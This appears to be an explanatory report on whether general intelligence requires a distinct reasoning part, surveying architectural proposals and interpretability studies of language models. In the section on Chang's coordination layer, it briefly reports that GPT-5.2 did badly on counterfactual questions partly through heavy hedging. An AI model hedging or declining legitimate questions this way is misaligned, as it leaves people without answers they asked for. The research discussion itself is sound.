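Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks language models lack the core algorithm of intelligence. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom 1", he argued that this algorithm is fairly simple but that nobody has discovered it yet. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which appears to use similar learning machinery for very different jobs. He also argues that people invented language, science and industry without anyone to imitate, and that evolution can't have prepared them specifically for building rockets. He thinks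 language models get much of their ability from text written by people who already had the algorithm.

If Byrnes is right, general intelligence would come from one powerful learning method rather than many modules. His view is closer to a general core than to Soar, although he also expects a separate part to supply basic drives, as he thinks older regions of the brain do for the cortex.

People learn from far less data than language models do, which supports Byrnes's view. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before the age of thirteen, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many. Evolution may have given the child a head start, and children also learn by seeing and touching, but it's hard to believe that today's training methods are the best possible. But the brain doesn't show that the better method is simple, or that a system needs it to be general.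 AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 also count against a strong version of the claim about imitation, since nobody had written those solutions down. The solutions still relied on concepts that people had developed. Byrnes's challenge is to build up a whole field without such help, which language models have yet to do.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that no single advance could be enough. Bakshi, a lawyer, lists 23 constraints drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that a system's symbols must refer to things in the world, partly because otherwise it couldn't act as a witness or sign a contract. Such requirements seem to be as much about taking part in human institutions as about learning new tasks, so a system might fail some of them and still be general in the ordinary sense.

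### Chang's coordination layer

Edward Chang accepts that language models aren't enough for AGI but wants to build on them. He compares a model to an ocean full of patterns and argues that it lacks a way to catch the right ones. His coordination layer has four levels:

1. **Anchoring** provides examples and instructions that bring up the relevant patterns.
2. **Verification** checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer.
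3. **Persistence** records earlier commitments and the reasons for them.
4. **Governance** manages debate between agents and decides whether to answer, revise or refuse.

For the furniture company, anchoring would put the refund policy in the prompt. Verification would catch a reply that promised $60 when the calculated refund was $40. Persistence would keep the new address on record, and governance would pass the letter to an employee if the agents couldn't agree.

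Chang describes anchoring with a score, $S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k$. Here $\rho_d$ is how strongly the examples evoke the intended pattern, $d_r$ is how much the output changes when someone rewords the prompt, $k$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets how much the score drops as examples are added. The model follows the intended pattern when that pattern scores higher than the model's usual habit. The benefit of extra examples levels off while the penalty keeps growing, so too many can lower the score. Chang admits that the theory describes behaviour better than it predicts it.

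Chang's evidence comes from tests of reliability. On 100 arithmetic problems with false hints, GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while GPT-4o did so 4.2% of the time and GPT-5.1 11.4%. With the coordination layer, GPT-5.1's rate fell to zero, and it still followed 88% of valid hints. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The layer also used extra computing power to check and retry answers, and Chang doesn't report how a single model would do with the same amount.

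Chang offers a clear test of his central claim. On CausalT5k, a set of questions about cause and effect, leading models scored at least 96% for safety on questions about what someone observed. On counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 20%. Chang predicts that no model improved by scaling or reinforcement learning alone will bring its counterfactual score within ten points of its observational score. If one does, he will consider the claim false.

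Success would refute Chang, but failure could have causes other than a missing component. GPT-5.2 did badly partly because it hedged so much, and the hedging could come from how OpenAI trained it. The models Chang tested are also no longer the best available.

### The case against special machinery

The usual reply to proposals like these is Sutton's bitter lesson, and work on architectures has produced more examples of it. Language models acquired far more knowledge from text than people wrote into Soar, and reasoning models learned to do much of what Tree of Thoughts had done for GPT-4. If this continues, an ordinary model with a notebook, a few tools and a short control program may be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same Davos meeting in January 2026 that models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in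 several fields within two. On that timetable, there would be little time to develop a new architecture.

Learning doesn't replace every kind of design, however. People designed the transformer, and it succeeded because it made learning from huge amounts of data easier. Structure can last if it improves learning, though it tends to lose out as models improve if it contains people's own solutions to a problem. LeCun and Byrnes are proposing structure that improves learning, so the bitter lesson is not a strong objection to either of them. It is a stronger objection to Chang's layer, because developers can train models to check their own reasoning and refuse when unsure.

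### What would tell the two sides apart

Both sides expect future systems to have better memory and planning, so progress on these alone won't settle the dispute. LeCun's view implies that models trained mainly on language will keep failing at ordinary physical work in unfamiliar places, even with good tools. His opponents expect general models to learn such work from enough video and robot data. There are early signs of this. FutureSearch reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, though simulations are usually easier than real physical work.

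Byrnes predicts that a new kind of algorithm could take a small team from unimpressive results to superhuman AI with little extra research and modest computing power. People who credit scaling expect the leading systems to keep coming from the companies with the most computing power, and to improve more gradually.

The two sides also disagree about how much the added parts will matter over time. If training can replace them, the same memory or verification software should help each new model less than the last, but if general intelligence needs them, it should keep helping however good models become. ARC Prize could test this by running each new model with and without the software that raised GPT-6's score by 37 points, on games hard enough that neither version gets a perfect score.

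## Is there a distinct general-purpose reasoning part inside today's models?

A model could contain a reasoning module that no engineer designed. Language models learned grammar through training, without anyone programming it in, and they might acquire a general problem-solver the same way. General intelligence would then literally be a part of the network, one that did the reasoning on any subject, from algebra to a late delivery. The common factor in models' test scores can't show whether such a part exists, so researchers have to look inside the networks.

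### Tracing, switching off and comparing

As a network processes text, each of its nodes, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. Reading neurons one at a time usually reveals little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers could then trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

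Researchers gave Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The trace came from a substitute model and was only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features in Haiku itself with features for California. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked in two steps, although it was also using a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

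Researchers can also switch off some neurons and see which tasks the model fails, or list the neurons that matter most for each of two tasks and count how many appear on both lists. All these methods miss a lot. Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a list of shared neurons doesn't show what those neurons compute.

### The argument that training favours a general problem-solver

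There are a million addition problems with two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A network could store every answer, or it could store the 100 sums of two single digits and a procedure for carrying. The second option takes up far less space and also works on problems that weren't in the training data. In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to problem-solving in general. They argued that if training is varied enough, a model may do best by learning to search, which means comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best meets a goal represented inside the model. Search can handle situations that no stored rule covers, and a short search procedure can replace a very long list of rules.

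The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made the argument more specific in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). A general-purpose search procedure accepts new goals, as route-finding software accepts any two places. It can also call itself to solve parts of a problem. For example, to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Wentworth expects training to find such procedures partly because a simple solution leaves many parameters free to vary, so a larger share of the network's possible parameter settings contain it.

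The argument may overestimate the pressure to be simple. Training rewards correct answers directly and short procedures only indirectly. A model with eight billion parameters has room for many special rules, and if its training data cover nearly every case, there is little to gain from replacing them. A search procedure can also be short to write down but slow to run. Most language models compute each token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how long they can search before producing it. Reasoning models partly escape this limit by writing out intermediate steps. The argument is also about finished solutions, but training might settle on rough rules early and then only refine them.

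Some networks learn to plan. Lindsey and colleagues cite work on a chess network that represents good future moves and uses them to choose the current one. In their own study of Haiku writing poetry, they found that features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were often active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they replaced the planned word with a different one in a sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the new word 70% of the time.

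None of this amounts to general-purpose search. The chess network can't take on another goal, and nobody has shown that the mechanism behind Haiku's rhymes is used to plan anything else. But the fact that researchers haven't found a general search procedure is only weak evidence that there isn't one. As the blog post *Searching for Search* points out, they don't have a clear idea of what search is or which algorithms networks tend to learn, so they could easily overlook it.

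### Machinery that many tasks share

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified traces. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, so sharing may increase with scale.

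The closest thing to a general reasoning part comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It describes a small set of activity patterns inside Claude, each linked to a word that the model is disposed to produce at some point, though not necessarily next. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds them by calculating

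$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ when the model processes token $t$.
- $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one, from which the model selects its next token.
- The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list would change the second.
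- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many positions in a thousand texts.

Multiplying a list of activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words. When Claude has to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" appears in this ranking although it is in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answers six. In another test, Anthropic asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France and replaced the pattern for France with the one for China. All four answers changed to those for China, so the four kinds of look-up were using the same representation of the country.

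Anthropic then removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity.

That sounds very much like a reasoning module, but the removal experiment could give the same result if Claude's workspace only held intermediate results while other parts of the network did the reasoning. Suppose the furniture company's employees can share their results only by writing them on a whiteboard. Without it, they couldn't finish any job that needs two people, even though the employees are the ones who judge damage and plan deliveries.

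The workspace is also not a separate piece of the network. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside views that Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache point out that the workspace's patterns are spread over ordinary neurons that also carry other information. Their theory of the human brain inspired much of the research. Anthropic was studying its own model, but in the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an openly available one.

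### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general procedure, because children learn one at school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four models with up to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead.

Researchers replaced activations with those from a different sum, one component at a time, to see which components affected the answer. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to do the arithmetic, and 91% of these followed a recognisable rule. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron activates because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem. Each rule is too crude to give the answer on its own, but together they favour 158.

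Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The researchers also examined one of the models at different stages of training. The rules already accounted for most of the model's performance at the earliest stage studied, and they developed gradually, with no sign that a proper algorithm was replacing them. This fits the worry that training only refines rough rules. However, the models had to answer immediately, and they treated a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes the school method of adding digit by digit harder to learn.

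Haiku's arithmetic is made of separate small parts, but the model can use them in quite different tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, near 92, with a rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The feature for that rule was also active when Haiku had to complete a citation with the year of a journal's 36th volume. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

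### When models fail to reuse what they have learned

Such reuse is far from reliable. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in words. It listed the 1% of units that mattered most for each format. The overlap below is the share of all listed units that appear on both lists.

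| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Two random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.5%, so the models reuse some of their machinery even in Italian. Models with more overlap in English tended to be more accurate in English. When a model barely used its digit machinery on a problem in words, it nearly always got the answer wrong. These models had no further training as assistants and had to answer without writing out any steps, so the leading models would do much better. But the result suggests a model's skill extends to a new format only as far as the model reuses its existing machinery there.

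Knowledge can be divided up in the same way. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked when two models became able to produce facts in different question formats during training. In about half of the cases they tested, a model that could produce a fact in one format didn't produce it in another by the expected time, although it could already handle that format for other facts. They also found small groups of components that affected one fact in one format and hardly anything else. But they searched specifically for format-specific components, so their results can't rule out shared ones. A model could have a single representation of France, as Claude seems to, and still use different routes to reach it.

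*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can perform perfectly and still be badly fragmented inside. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by calculating the colour at each point. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second learned to copy the finished skull through ordinary training.

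The pictures looked identical, but the Picbreeder network mostly used the same calculations for both sides of the face, and changing one parameter could alter the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. The trained network calculated the two sides separately, and similar changes only distorted the picture. The order of learning may explain this difference. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, whereas the other network was trained directly on the final image. Language models are also trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they might learn a separate version of arithmetic for use in calculus.

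A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and the evidence from language models is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make that mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might eventually unify such skills, but it might also just cover the missing cases and leave the skills separate.

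### Separate kinds of reasoning in larger models

One of the broadest comparisons so far suggests that models are organised somewhere between a single reasoning part and thousands of unrelated rules. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task, then disrupted those neurons and measured the effect on the other tasks. The average overlap between these sets of neurons was 12.9% for tasks of the same broad kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

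| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Each kind of reasoning depended mostly on its own neurons, whereas a central reasoning part should have made arithmetic, social and physical problems fail together. Formal reasoning is still fairly broad, since it covers both logic puzzles and computer programs. The much weaker GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, so the finer divisions seem to come with the ability to reason.

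But the method could easily miss a general mechanism. It finds neurons whose activity differs between two versions of a problem with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It would miss neurons that do the same thing in both versions, however much the model relies on them. Patterns spread thinly over many neurons, like those in Claude's workspace, would also be hard to detect. That may be why Han and colleagues found separate systems while Anthropic found a shared one.

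### What the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model do

People who think all intelligence is specialised often point to mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral, from 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Developers like this design mainly because it lets them run a large network with less computation.

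Mixtral's developers looked for experts that specialize in subjects such as law or biology, as the name "expert" suggests, and found little sign of them. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated their test on a newer model with a similar result. Few experts received much more text from any one subject than that subject's share of the data would predict, and each seemed to handle a mix of very narrow, unrelated topics.

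The division of labour among experts often depends more on the form of the text than on its subject. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that tokens with similar linguistic functions take similar routes through the experts, although nobody trained the model to do this. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the later layers did jobs like closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The words "shelf" and "cracked" in the customer's letter might go to different experts, which might also process parts of a chemistry paper.

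The subject of a text has some effect on which parts of a model process it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that even tokens that appeared in every subject used partly different neurons depending on the subject. But the neurons were divided by subject within experts, so each expert served several subjects. A different router can make experts specialize more clearly. With the modified router in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), one expert in a small model handled 78% of the code tokens and 65% of the mathematics tokens.

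So these models do specialise internally, but unlike separate products for separate jobs, their experts are trained together, rely on layers that every token passes through, and can't answer a question alone.

### A part, or a property of the whole network?

In the models researchers have examined, generality looks more like a property of the whole network than a separate part of it. These models rely on many partly specialised components, some of which are useful in surprisingly varied situations. In Claude, at least, the components share results through a common set of patterns. This set is the best candidate for a general reasoning part, but so far the evidence that it carries information is stronger than the evidence that it solves problems.

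Current methods can't show whether the leading models have a distinct reasoning part. Most of these experiments used smaller or older models and asked for an immediate answer, whereas the most impressive results of 2026 involved long reasoning. A model that reasons in writing runs the same network again for every token, and each step can use different components. Elhelo and colleagues found signs of this. When they disabled the components for a fact in one question format, written reasoning recovered most of the lost performance. When they disabled the components for other formats, written reasoning suffered more than direct answering did, which suggests that it had been using them. If much of a model's generality comes from combining components over many steps, researchers won't find it in any one place. That wouldn't count against the general core reading, which concerns only the model's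 place in a product.
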